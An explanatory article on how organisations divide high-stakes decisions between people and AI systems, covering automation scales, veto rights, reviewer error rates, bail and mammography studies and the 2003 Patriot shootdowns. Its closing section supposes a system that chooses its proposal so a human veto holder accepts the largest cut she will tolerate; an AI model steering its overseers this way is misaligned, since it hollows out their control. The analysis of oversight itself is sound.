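# Human-AI decision contracts: veto rights, disclosure of AI involvement and stated uncertainty in high-stakes decisions

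## What a decision contract between people and an AI system settles

A decision contract is the set of written terms by which an organisation divides a high-stakes decision between people and an AI system. The terms specify who proposes an outcome, who decides, who can stop the result, who must be told that a model took part, and how the system reports its own uncertainty. "Decision contract" is not an established legal term. Many organisations have never put their terms in one document, so a reader may have to piece them together from a purchase agreement, a staff manual and software settings. Much of the vocabulary predates current AI and comes from engineers who worked on underwater vehicles, aircraft and warships.

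In a hypothetical benefits office, a model trained on past claims assesses 1,000 new ones each month and recommends granting or refusing each. Eighty of its recommendations are wrong. Some would refuse money to people who are entitled to it, and others would pay people who are not. An official signs every decision. If she signed all 1,000 without reading them, the office would make all 80 of the model's errors under her signature.

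The signature therefore settles little. The office must also decide whether the model's recommendation appears on screen before the official has read the claim or only after she has recorded her own view. It must decide whether she may choose any lawful outcome or has only a veto, which lets her stop a proposed result but not necessarily choose another. It must also decide whether claims wait for her or go out as the model recommended if she does not respond, for example because she is ill.

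Other terms cover what people know, including whether the claimant learns that a model took part and, if so, whether that happens before the decision or only on appeal. The screen may show only "refuse", or it may show "refuse, 70%", but the percentage helps only if the office knows how often recommendations at 70% turn out to be right. The file may hold the recommendation and the official's reasons as well as the final outcome. If it holds only the outcome, nobody can later work out how many of the 80 errors she caught. The contract also settles who can change these terms. If a manager can switch on automatic approval during a backlog, or the supplier can do it in a software update, every other term lasts only until one of them does.

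### The parties, and who bargains with whom

The office is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions. The official is the reviewer, who must approve, change or reject what the system proposes, and the claimant is the affected person. The developer built the model and often still maintains it. The developer may never see a claim, but it chooses the default settings, which a busy office may well leave unchanged.

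These people and organisations can bargain with each other. The office and the developer negotiate over price, access to logs and the right to alter thresholds. Officials, alone or through a union, can press for smaller caseloads or for a rule on who is responsible when a decision they signed is wrong. Claimants rarely take part in these negotiations, and depend on legislators and courts to set terms for them.

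The model has no legal standing as a party to the contract and cannot consent to it. Its actions follow the terms only as far as engineers have built software that enforces them. For example, engineers can prevent the program from sending refusal letters by leaving out the command to send them. A staff manual that says "the model only advises" will not stop the letters if the software can still send them.

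Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a chapter prepared for a NATO technical report, treated the relation as delegation from a supervisor to a subordinate and deliberately did not specify which of the two is the human. This is a sensible precaution because the official has formal authority (the right to decide), but real authority (effective control over what is decided) may lie elsewhere.

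### Levels of automation

The oldest widely used way to write down who decides is a scale of ten levels, from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set it out in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. The original table ran to three pages, and later authors usually print a condensed form. The table below paraphrases that form and adds a column for the benefits office.

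| Level | What the computer does | If the official does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The claim waits |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The claim waits |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The claim waits |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The claim waits |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The claim waits |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then carries out its suggestion | The recommendation takes effect |
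| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The decision has already gone out |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The decision has already gone out |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program so determines | The decision has already gone out |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | The decision has already gone out |

At level 5 the person must approve each decision, at level 6 the person can veto it within a time limit, and from level 7 upwards the person is at most informed. For a decision contract, the step from 5 to 6 probably matters more than any other on the scale, because at level 6 a recommendation takes effect if the person does nothing. Suppose the official falls behind and leaves 200 recommendations unopened. At level 5, 200 people are left waiting for an answer, which is a hardship for any who have rent to pay. At level 6, the office issues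 200 decisions that no person has looked at, and if the errors are spread evenly, 16 of them are wrong.

A single number also doesn't show how the level of automation varies within a system. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can set a different level for each. The benefits office may use level 5 for the decision itself and close to level 10 for collecting the evidence. If the software then fails to fetch a medical certificate, the official approves or rejects a recommendation based on an incomplete file, and her screen may not show that anything is missing. She still has full power over the decision, but it does little to help her catch that error. Parasuraman and his colleagues also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing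 it, and can create new demands for coordination.

Miller added two further dimensions that apply easily to offices. The first is how abstract the delegated task is. "Get me to Los Angeles on Monday" leaves far more to a subordinate than an order that names the booking site, the non-stop flight and the rental car. The second is how many resources come with the task. A subordinate who may commit $5,000 without asking has more autonomy than one who must ask above $100. In the benefits office, the first dimension is the difference between checking an address and deciding a claim, and the second is a ceiling on the award that the model may propose or issue.

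Miller distinguished seven grades of authority, from full delegation through "inform", "override", "approval", "recommend" and "monitor" down to none. "Monitor" has no counterpart in the condensed ten-level list. In this grade, the person starts the work and the machine only comments on it, so the first proposal always comes from the person. Miller also let the grade vary within one job. In his example of a reconnaissance flight, the automation might need approval to get an aircraft airborne, have full authority to fly it to the target, and only be able to recommend how to photograph what it finds there.

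Critics of the single scale object that it treats human control and automation as opposites, when a designer could aim for a great deal of both. The names of levels also mean different things in different schemes, so an office that takes a name from one scheme and its definition from another can write the opposite of what it means. In Miller's scheme, "inform" means that the supervisor hears about the action but cannot override it. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), written at the Dutch research organisation TNO, proposes eight named levels for teams of people and uncrewed boats. At its "Informed" level, the human assigns every task and can approve or intervene at any stage.

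At level 4 of the same framework, "task delegation", the human selects among tasks that the automation proposes, and the framework classes the human as "in the loop". But if the human selects nothing within a set time, the automation goes ahead with its own proposal. The matching design for safety-critical actions is called "human-approved execution", yet it too runs either on explicit approval or when a visible countdown expires. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, an action that proceeds when the countdown ends belongs at level 6. A contract therefore has to state what happens when the human doesn't respond, because neither "approved" nor "in the loop" settles it.

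### Working agreements

A scale lists the positions a machine can take but does not settle which of them it may take at a given time. That question becomes pressing once the machine can change position by itself. Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft (2009), in *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, encountered this problem on warships. A combat management system is the software a crew uses to track the aircraft and vessels around its ship, identify which are hostile and decide whether to use force. The three engineers wanted adaptive automation, which shifts work to the machine when people have too much to do and returns it when things are quiet, because bored operators, like overloaded ones, lose track of the situation.

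The danger is that the machine takes over most when the crew is least able to object. A proposed remedy was a set of "working agreements" between human and machine. Each agreement consists of a lower and an upper limit on automation, which the end user sets in advance so that the machine cannot take responsibility that nobody meant to give it.

De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, described a system with four levels of automation. At ADVICE, the crew can press a key to see the machine's assessment. At CONSENT, the machine compares its assessment of the situation with the crew's and signals any discrepancy. At VETO, it acts and alerts the crew, who can intervene, and at SYSTEM, it takes over the task entirely. The system allocates work separately for each task and each "track", meaning each aircraft or vessel on the display. A crew could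 therefore let the machine identify airliners at SYSTEM level but forbid it to go beyond CONSENT for decisions about whether to fire.

Two kinds of event shift work to the machine. The first is a specific danger that the crew has missed, such as a missile that has come within a set distance with no response, or a track still unidentified at a critical range. The second is general overload, which the software estimates from the number and difficulty of the tracks, the crew's reaction times, and the differences between the crew's picture of the situation and the machine's. A benefits office could copy much of this. The specific danger would be a claim about to miss a statutory deadline, and the upper bound on automation might allow the model to approve grants below a fixed sum during a backlog but never to refuse any claim.

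De Greef and Arciszewski accepted that human and machine will inevitably differ at times, but they took a growing number of differences as a sign that the human is struggling. That may be reasonable on a ship, where new sensor data quickly makes a crew's picture of the situation out of date, but it deserves more caution in an office. There, the same rule would count an official who disagrees with the model more often as needing relief from her work, even though her job may be precisely to disagree.

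These agreements were tested less than their detailed design suggests. In a first experiment, eighteen university students ran a simplified workstation with 9, 19 or 34 tracks in range and rated their workload every 100 seconds. The ratings rose with the number and awkwardness of the tracks, which supports the way the software estimates workload but is not evidence about the agreements.

In a second experiment, four warfare officers and four assistants of the Royal Netherlands Navy worked through scenarios of about 20 minutes on a simulated ship. They performed clearly better with adaptive automation than without it, and reported no difference in workload or trust. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (De Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx, 2010) appears to describe the same trial. It reports an overall efficiency effect of 60%, rising to 65% in the more complicated asymmetrical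 scenarios, and no negative side effects.

The effects are large, but the trial had only eight people. More importantly, it compared a system that shifted work with one that did not. It did not compare crews with and without agreed bounds, so it cannot show whether the bounds kept responsibility where the crew wanted it. The case for the bounds rests on a decent argument rather than on trial evidence.

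Later designers of human-machine teams have described the working agreement as a "design pattern", a software engineering term for a reusable solution to a recurring problem. The pattern covers why a team needs an agreement, where one applies, what setting one up requires and how to measure whether it works. Neighbouring air traffic control units provide a precedent between people, with letters of agreement that set the procedures they use with each other.

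Van Tuijn and colleagues also built on patterns. In their design, the crew chooses before the mission which actions wait for a human and which the boats carry out by themselves. The crew can also lock critical tasks so that nobody can switch them to autonomous mode partway through. Two naval experts tried the first interfaces, and two more tried a revised one. The experts preferred different levels of autonomy for different steps of a decision. The designers listed confusion over who is in control as a risk and gave the execution scheme's status as "concept". Organisations now write comparable delegation policies for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out sequences of actions.

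In the naval work, the people on the ship who work within the bounds also set them, whereas in the benefits office managers and the developer are likely to set them. The official who signs 1,000 decisions a month may have had no say in how many she must sign or how long she has for each.

The official may then start rubber-stamping, which means approving proposals without a judgement that could have led to rejection. The problem is old. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described jobs that give operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", and Bainbridge (1983) found one of the ironies of automation in the tasks that designers leave to people. Part of the reason an official stops using her right to refuse may be that the model's recommendation is correct 920 times in 1,000.

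## Deciding which decisions stay with people

An official who approves recommendations without checking them may be acting sensibly. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why with a model of a superior and a subordinate. The subordinate investigates several projects and recommends one. The superior has the right to choose and can investigate too, but investigating takes time and effort. If she finds out what the projects are worth, she picks her own favourite, whatever he proposed. If she finds out nothing, accepting his proposal is better for her than picking blindly, because some of the projects would be disastrous and his favourite usually benefits her too.

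When she accepts a proposal in this way, she still has formal authority but he has real authority. Suppose her investigation succeeds 30% of the time and his 90%. She makes a real choice in 30% of cases. He effectively decides in 63% (0.7 × 0.9), although she could overrule him every time. In the remaining 7%, neither knows enough and nothing happens.

According to Aghion and Tirole, real authority can move to subordinates even though the superior gives up no rights. The conditions they listed for this include overload, urgency and having several superiors who share the job of intervening. They also mentioned the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished.

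In the benefits office, the official acts as the superior and the model as the subordinate. If she works 160 hours a month and does nothing but decide claims, 1,000 claims a month leave her less than ten minutes for each. A contract that gives her every decision but also that many claims may already have moved most of the real authority to the model. Reserving a decision for a person, so that the system may inform it but not make it, therefore requires giving that person enough time and information as well as the right to decide.

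### How a better AI changes the reviewer's effort

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this theory to an organisation with a human employee and an AI. The organisation first decides which of them has the final say. The human then chooses how hard to investigate. Her effort, *e*, is the probability that she finds out what the options are worth. The AI finds this out at no extra cost, with a probability *E* that everyone knows. Whichever one lacks the final say reports its findings in a form the other can verify, and the other then chooses an option.

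The human and the organisation don't want exactly the same thing. An official might prefer outcomes that bring fewer complaints, for instance. She gets a benefit *b* from her own favourite option and only β*b* from the organisation's favourite, where β lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far she shares its interests. Set *b* at 1 and let effort cost her *e*²/2. Her expected payoff is then:

- if she decides: *e* + (1 − *e*)*E*β − *e*²/2, which is highest at *e* = 1 − *E*β
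- if the AI decides: *E*β + (1 − *E*)*e* − *e*²/2, which is highest at *e* = 1 − *E*

With *E* = 0.8 and β = 0.5, her effort is 0.6 when she decides and 0.2 when the AI does. If she has the final say and learns nothing, she can fall back on the AI's suggestion, which is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 on average. A successful investigation gives her 1, a gain of 0.6. If the AI has the final say, her findings matter only in the 20% of cases where the AI has found nothing, so her expected gain is 0.2. She increases her effort until the burden of doing a little more equals the expected benefit.

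When *E* rises to 0.9, her effort falls to 0.55 if she decides and to 0.1 if the AI does. A better AI gives her a more attractive fallback when she has authority, and leaves fewer cases that need her when the AI has it. Having the final say slows the fall in her effort but doesn't prevent it. The more she shares the organisation's interests, the more readily she relies on the AI.

Whether the organisation should mind depends on another number, α, the share of its best possible payoff that it gets when the human picks her own favourite. The table uses the same formulas, with *E* = 0.8, β = 0.5 and the organisation's best payoff set to 1. Without an AI, the human makes full effort under this cost function, so the organisation gets exactly α.

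| | No AI | Human decides, with AI | AI decides, with human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's choices suit the organisation well (α = 0.9) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Human's choices suit it less well (α = 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

In the first row, the organisation loses by giving its employee an AI that is right 80% of the time, because the AI's help doesn't make up for the drop in her effort from 1 to 0.6. In the second row, the organisation gains from the AI and gains more by letting it decide. The switch between human and AI authority comes at an α of about 0.86.

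Athey and colleagues concluded that an organisation may rationally limit the quality of its AI. They called one design "unreliable AI", which performs below what is technically feasible so that people keep working. Another, "antagonistic AI", favours outcomes the employee dislikes, so that she investigates harder to avoid them. A benefits office that did this would be putting bad recommendations into people's claims to keep its staff attentive, and would struggle to defend that to the claimants.

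The model is theoretical and has no data behind it. It differs most from the benefits office in its main version, where the AI either finds the right option or recommends nothing, whereas the office's 80 wrong recommendations may look exactly like the 920 right ones. Athey and colleagues do add an AI that sometimes recommends a worse option, but the human in that version still investigates only for her own benefit. They also set aside pay and job design to concentrate on who decides, and they leave out fatigue, the gradual loss of skill and the claimant. The formulas treat the AI's failures and the human's as unrelated, though a missing document is likely to make both fail on the same claim. The numbers are therefore of little practical use, but the direction of the results is plausible, and experiments on how people defer to wrong advice, which a later section covers, bear on it more directly.

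### When a reviewer reduces errors

A simpler calculation takes the reviewer's performance as given and shows whether it helps. Review reduces the number of errors only if

catch rate × share of wrong proposals > wrongful-override rate × share of right proposals.

The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects, and the wrongful-override rate is the share of correct recommendations that she changes to wrong decisions. Suppose the benefits official catches 60% of the 80 wrong recommendations and overturns 5% of the 920 correct ones. She removes 48 errors and adds 46, so reviewing all 1,000 recommendations reduces the number of wrong decisions from 80 to 78.

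She finds well over half of the model's mistakes and leaves 95% of its correct work alone, which would probably please most managers. But her overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right. Correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 11.5 to 1, which means she has to be more than 11.5 times as likely to overturn a wrong one as a right one. She overturns 94 recommendations and is right on 48 of them.

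If the developer then halves the model's errors to 40 and the official works as before, she catches 24 of them and wrongly overturns 48 of the 960 correct recommendations. The office now makes 64 errors, where the model alone would have made 40. She is no worse at her job, but to reduce errors she must now be more than 24 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a correct one, which is more than twice the earlier ratio. Nobody in the office would notice the change without counting errors, because she still catches 60% of the model's mistakes.

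The condition treats all errors as equally bad, which they may not be. If her 48 catches are all wrongful refusals and her 46 mistakes are all wrongful payments, many offices would consider the review worthwhile even though the total number of errors barely changes. If the types were reversed, the review would do more harm than good. An office using the condition has to count wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately and decide how much worse one is than the other.

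### People, AI and the two together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together on the same task. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, combinations did better than people alone by a *g* of 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

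The second comparison is demanding because an organisation doesn't always know beforehand whether people or the AI will do better alone. The results split by who was better alone are more useful to the benefits office. The combination did better than either when people were better alone (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as most decision contracts prescribe.

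Three tasks with the same interface and the same pool of participants illustrate the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesized that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI, which fits the break-even condition. In the hotel task, participants must have been wrong more often than right when they departed from the AI's answer.

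Results were also worse for decisions than for creative work. Choosing among fixed options gave a loss of 0.27, while tasks such as writing gave a gain of 0.19 that could be due to chance. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

Most of these experiments predate current generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative systems, using AI agents to search for studies, screen them and extract the data. Its latest run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, and almost none of the studies were in the earlier set. Human-AI combinations outperformed people alone by 0.53, close to the earlier figure. Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, the combinations did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

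The repetition is reassuring but has weaknesses. The three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. They also found more benefit where people and AI handled different parts of a task, and where the AI explained itself, which the 2024 analysis had not found. These differences may come from other features of the experiments. Results vary widely between studies in both analyses, so a particular office can use the averages to identify risks but not to predict its own results. A benefits model trained on past claims is, if anything, closer to the older studies, because Vaccaro and colleagues excluded simple predictive models from the new analysis.

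A person with the last word can still improve a capable system's results. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a conventional optimisation algorithm produced a stock recommendation, which then went to a person, to a language model, or to a language model and then a person. The third arrangement scored 0.534 on average over three test problems, against 0.484 for the better of the other two, a gain of about 10%.

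#### Radiologists and judges

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with professional radiologists, who could reasonably be expected to do better than crowdworkers with little at stake in classifying hotel reviews. The experiment varied what information the radiologists received. Contextual information that the AI lacked improved their performance, but the AI's predictions did not, on average.

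Agarwal and colleagues traced the missing gain to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves. If a radiologist and an AI both rely on the same shadow on an image, a radiologist who counts the AI's agreement as separate evidence becomes too confident. The researchers concluded that, unless training or design can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance.

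Eric Topol of Scripps Research and Pranav Rajpurkar have argued for separate roles for AI and humans. In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from the Radiological Society of North America, Rajpurkar describes the field as stuck "between distrust and dependence" and considers neither full integration nor complete automation optimal.

Field data from a court support the same conclusion for most of the people involved. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason. They overrode about 12% of its release recommendations and more than half of its detention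 recommendations, or 18% of all recommendations.

A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. They also couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so they used the court's shift system, which assigns defendants to judges almost at random. Since the judges see similar defendants, the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges help to estimate what those jailed by stricter judges would have done.

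The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, at the same release rates. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the *Review of Economic Studies* version.

The skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a manager who monitored override rates could not have told them apart. This is awkward for anyone writing a contract, because the two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the less skilled judges gave far more to demographic factors such as race.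 The less skilled judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

This is strong evidence about prediction, but the setting may favor the algorithm. Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and hearings generally lasted under five minutes with few questions, so judges had little chance to learn things the algorithm couldn't know. The law also gave them one narrow aim, which made "accuracy" easy to define. A benefits official has to interpret rules as well as predict, and no one can check her interpretation against a court outcome such as rearrest.

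#### A trial that changed how many people look

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared AI-supported screening with standard practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported arm, an AI assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for 105,934 women, randomly assigned to the two arms in 2021 and 2022.

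The main measure was interval cancer, meaning cancer that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 cases per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The investigators had decided beforehand to consider AI support non-inferior if the results ruled out an increase of 20% or more. The results met that standard but did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

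Screening with AI support found 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom the readers correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both arms, and radiologists had less to read with AI support. For a decision contract, this is about the best result available from a randomised trial. It does not measure what the people contributed, because no arm used the AI alone and at least one radiologist read every examination. It supports giving some cases more human attention than others, which an office could also do by routing claims according to the model's confidence. It provides no evidence for removing people or for having them approve a machine's verdict on every case.

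### Reasons that do not rest on accuracy

Many people would want some decisions to stay with a person even if the model made fewer mistakes, so the benefits office cannot settle the question just by counting errors each time a new version of the model comes out. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them. The respondents were less willing to automate tasks in physical health, mental health and professional work than in travel or communication. When answering in their own words, many accepted that the AI could do much of the work while a person kept oversight or the final say. Because they were considering their own tasks rather than an office's decision on their claim, the survey shows only that people separate doing the work from having authority over it.

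Irreversibility is probably the most common reason for leaving a decision to a person. An office can pay back a wrongly refused benefit, but it can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. Irreversibility alone justifies delay and a second check, but it justifies leaving the decision to a person only if she brings something the model lacks. She may, for example, make different mistakes. A fault in the model affects every similar claim at once, while the errors of twenty officials are less likely to fall on the same people. When nobody can repair the damage, that difference matters even if the average error rates are equal.

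Contested values are another reason to keep decisions with people. Someone has to decide how many wrongful payments a benefits office will tolerate to avoid one wrongful refusal, and data on past claims cannot settle that. A model trained on those claims will reproduce whatever balance earlier officials struck. The study of bail judges separates the share of defendants a judge releases, which is partly a value judgement, from the order in which she ranks them by risk, which is a prediction. A benefits office could similarly have people who answer to the public set the threshold while the model ranks the claims. Contested values therefore justify human control of the policy more clearly than human control of each case.

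Accountability requires someone who can explain a decision and suffer consequences for a bad one, such as losing their job. A model can't suffer those consequences, and a person who signs off on a decision provides accountability only if they had real authority over it. An official with under ten minutes per claim and no record of the model's weaknesses would take the blame for errors she had little chance of catching, while the manager who set her caseload would not.

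The last reason to keep a decision with a person is respect for whoever it affects. On this view, a claimant who stands to lose her income is owed a hearing by someone who can understand what that would mean, whatever the effect on the error rate. The value of such a hearing is hard to measure, and people disagree about how much it should count. Defenders of this view rarely draw the conclusion that if the hearing is owed to the claimant, she should be able to give it up for a faster or more accurate decision. She could not waive accountability in the same way, because other claimants and taxpayers also have an interest in it.

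#### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to define what a person must contribute for control to be meaningful. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a philosophical basis in 2018. They derived two conditions for such control from a theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a process that they own and that responds to reasons.

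"Tracking" requires the whole system, including both people and software, to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. If a medical certificate ought to change the outcome of a claim, adding one to the file should change it. "Tracing" requires someone involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects. The benefits office fails this condition if the official assumes the developer tested the model, the developer assumes the official checks each claim, and neither knows how often the model is wrong.

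Neither condition requires a person to approve every case. An office could meet both with automatic grants that a competent manager has tested and answers for, and it could fail both even if people signed all 1,000 decisions. Liu and Xu are stricter about high-risk uses such as surgical robots, where they want AI only to support the people who make the final decision. They also concede that the concept has no universally accepted definition.

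#### The cost of a worse decision

The obvious objection to all four grounds is that less accurate human decisions also harm people. If officials working without the model got 120 of 1,000 monthly claims wrong instead of 80, reserving every decision for them would produce 40 more wrong outcomes a month. The people affected never agreed to be harmed for the sake of a principle, and they are owed respect too.

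This reply identifies a drawback of reserving decisions for people, but it doesn't defeat the case for doing so. The office can reduce the drawback by reserving only refusals, or only decisions whose consequences it can't reverse. The case for keeping a human decision looks weak where that decision is both less accurate and no easier to question.

### The decision to use nuclear weapons

The clearest existing example is the decision to use nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over that decision. Almost every reason to reserve a decision for people applies fully here, because the harm would be irreversible, nobody can collect an error rate, and no training data exist to teach a system when such a decision is right.

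The statement is a political commitment, not a treaty. It created no inspections or penalties and did not define human control. Biden left office two months later, and the statement does not legally bind his successor, so it now depends on each government choosing to honour it.

Its wording also covers only the decision to use the weapons and leaves open whether an AI may assess the warning of an attack or select the options that a president sees. A president with a few minutes to respond would have undisputed formal authority but, like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior, little time to check whether the recommendation is right.

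## How a human veto works and what weakens it

A president who can call off a launch and an official who can stop a letter refusing a claim both have a veto, but they need more than the right to say no in order to use it.

Suppose a benefits model recommends ending a man's housing payments because his file suggests that he has moved out. To veto this, the official needs notice of the proposal with enough detail to question it, such as the returned letter that the model relied on. She also needs time to read the file and perhaps telephone him. If she objects, her objection has to reach the payment software before the payments end, in a form that the software can process, because an email to a colleague may not stop the software from ending them.

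A contract also needs to say what happens after a veto, which is easy to leave out. If the official vetoes a proposal to end payments, the payments continue. If she vetoes a proposal to refuse a new claim, the claimant still receives nothing, because he was receiving nothing before. Unless she can also grant the claim, or send it to someone who can, her veto only leaves him waiting for a decision. He may even be worse off, since he could have appealed against a refusal but perhaps can't appeal while the claim is undecided.

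### Approval before action, and action unless someone objects

The British Parliament uses two procedures to check rules that ministers make under powers it has delegated. Under the affirmative procedure, a rule needs Parliament's explicit approval, so it fails if Parliament does nothing. Under the negative procedure, a rule becomes law unless Parliament rejects it within 40 days. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) gives these procedures as an example of a choice that many organisations face.

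The benefits office faces the same choice between levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Claims that the official hasn't opened wait in a queue at level 5, which requires approval, and go out with the model's errors at level 6. Managers will probably notice the queue, because claimants complain and waiting times get worse, but nothing draws their attention to the errors. Requiring approval also has a weakness, because the quickest way to clear the queue is to approve claims without reading them.

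The record is also misleading if the log marks every recommendation that nobody vetoed as "reviewed", because an official who read the file and agreed looks the same as one who was on leave. An office that uses veto windows should record whether anyone opened the file, and count decisions on unopened files as automatic. It can also let a grant take effect after two days unless someone objects, but require approval for a refusal. The choice depends on whether proceeding or waiting does more harm when nobody responds, and waiting may be more dangerous when a missile is incoming.

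### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, can work under either rule. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) drew on more than 35 years' experience with the system as an engineering psychologist to describe the consequences of using automatic mode.

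*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine successfully engaged ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), its flight path met the Patriot computer's very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent an identification signal and got no answer, most likely because the transponder had lost power without the aircrew knowing. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

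They had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. US Central Command found that they had followed procedure and the rules of engagement, and nobody faced discipline (American Forces Press Service, 2004).

Strictly, this was a failure of approval, because the crew launched the missile themselves. But they had little chance of finding a reason to refuse within a minute, when almost everything they could see supported the computer's classification.

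The F/A-18 shootdown shows more directly how a veto window can close. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so they had crews put the launchers on standby, which kept the computer from firing even though it stayed in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and the tactical director at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but because the computer was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and hit the F/A-18.

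Operators could still abort a missile in flight. An Army board concluded that there had been enough evidence to abort, and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley considered this hindsight bias. His objection is persuasive because the director had not meant to launch anything and had only the missile's flight time in which to use the veto.

The Air Force then took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own authorisation for every shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast to wait for authorisation. In Hawley's judgement, the new rule took Patriot out of the fight, and it was lucky that no more missiles came. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also recommended more human control of engagements, but together with training on confusing and surprising scenarios.

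The two shootdowns show that changing the rule may achieve little if the crew's time, information and training stay the same. Hawley concluded that an automated system operated by a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if human control is formally required. Two cases with several causes each are too little evidence to establish which rule is safer.

### Agenda power

A veto can be worth nothing to the person who holds it, even if they have plenty of time to decide. In 1978, the political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal explained why with a model in which one side makes a single proposal and the other can only accept or reject it. The proposer has agenda power, which is influence gained by choosing which options the decider sees.

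Suppose the benefits system proposes a cut to weekly payments, and an official can either accept it or veto it and leave payments unchanged. She thinks a £4 cut would be right, while the system's settings favour £10. She prefers whichever outcome is closer to £4, so she accepts any cut up to £8, which is as far from £4 as no cut at all. A system that accounts for this proposes £8, leaving her no better off than with no cut. If she could choose any cut from £0 to £10, she would choose £4.

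The veto limits the proposer, who would otherwise impose £10, until the veto holder's ideal amount reaches £5. From that point, she accepts £10 rather than leave things as they are.

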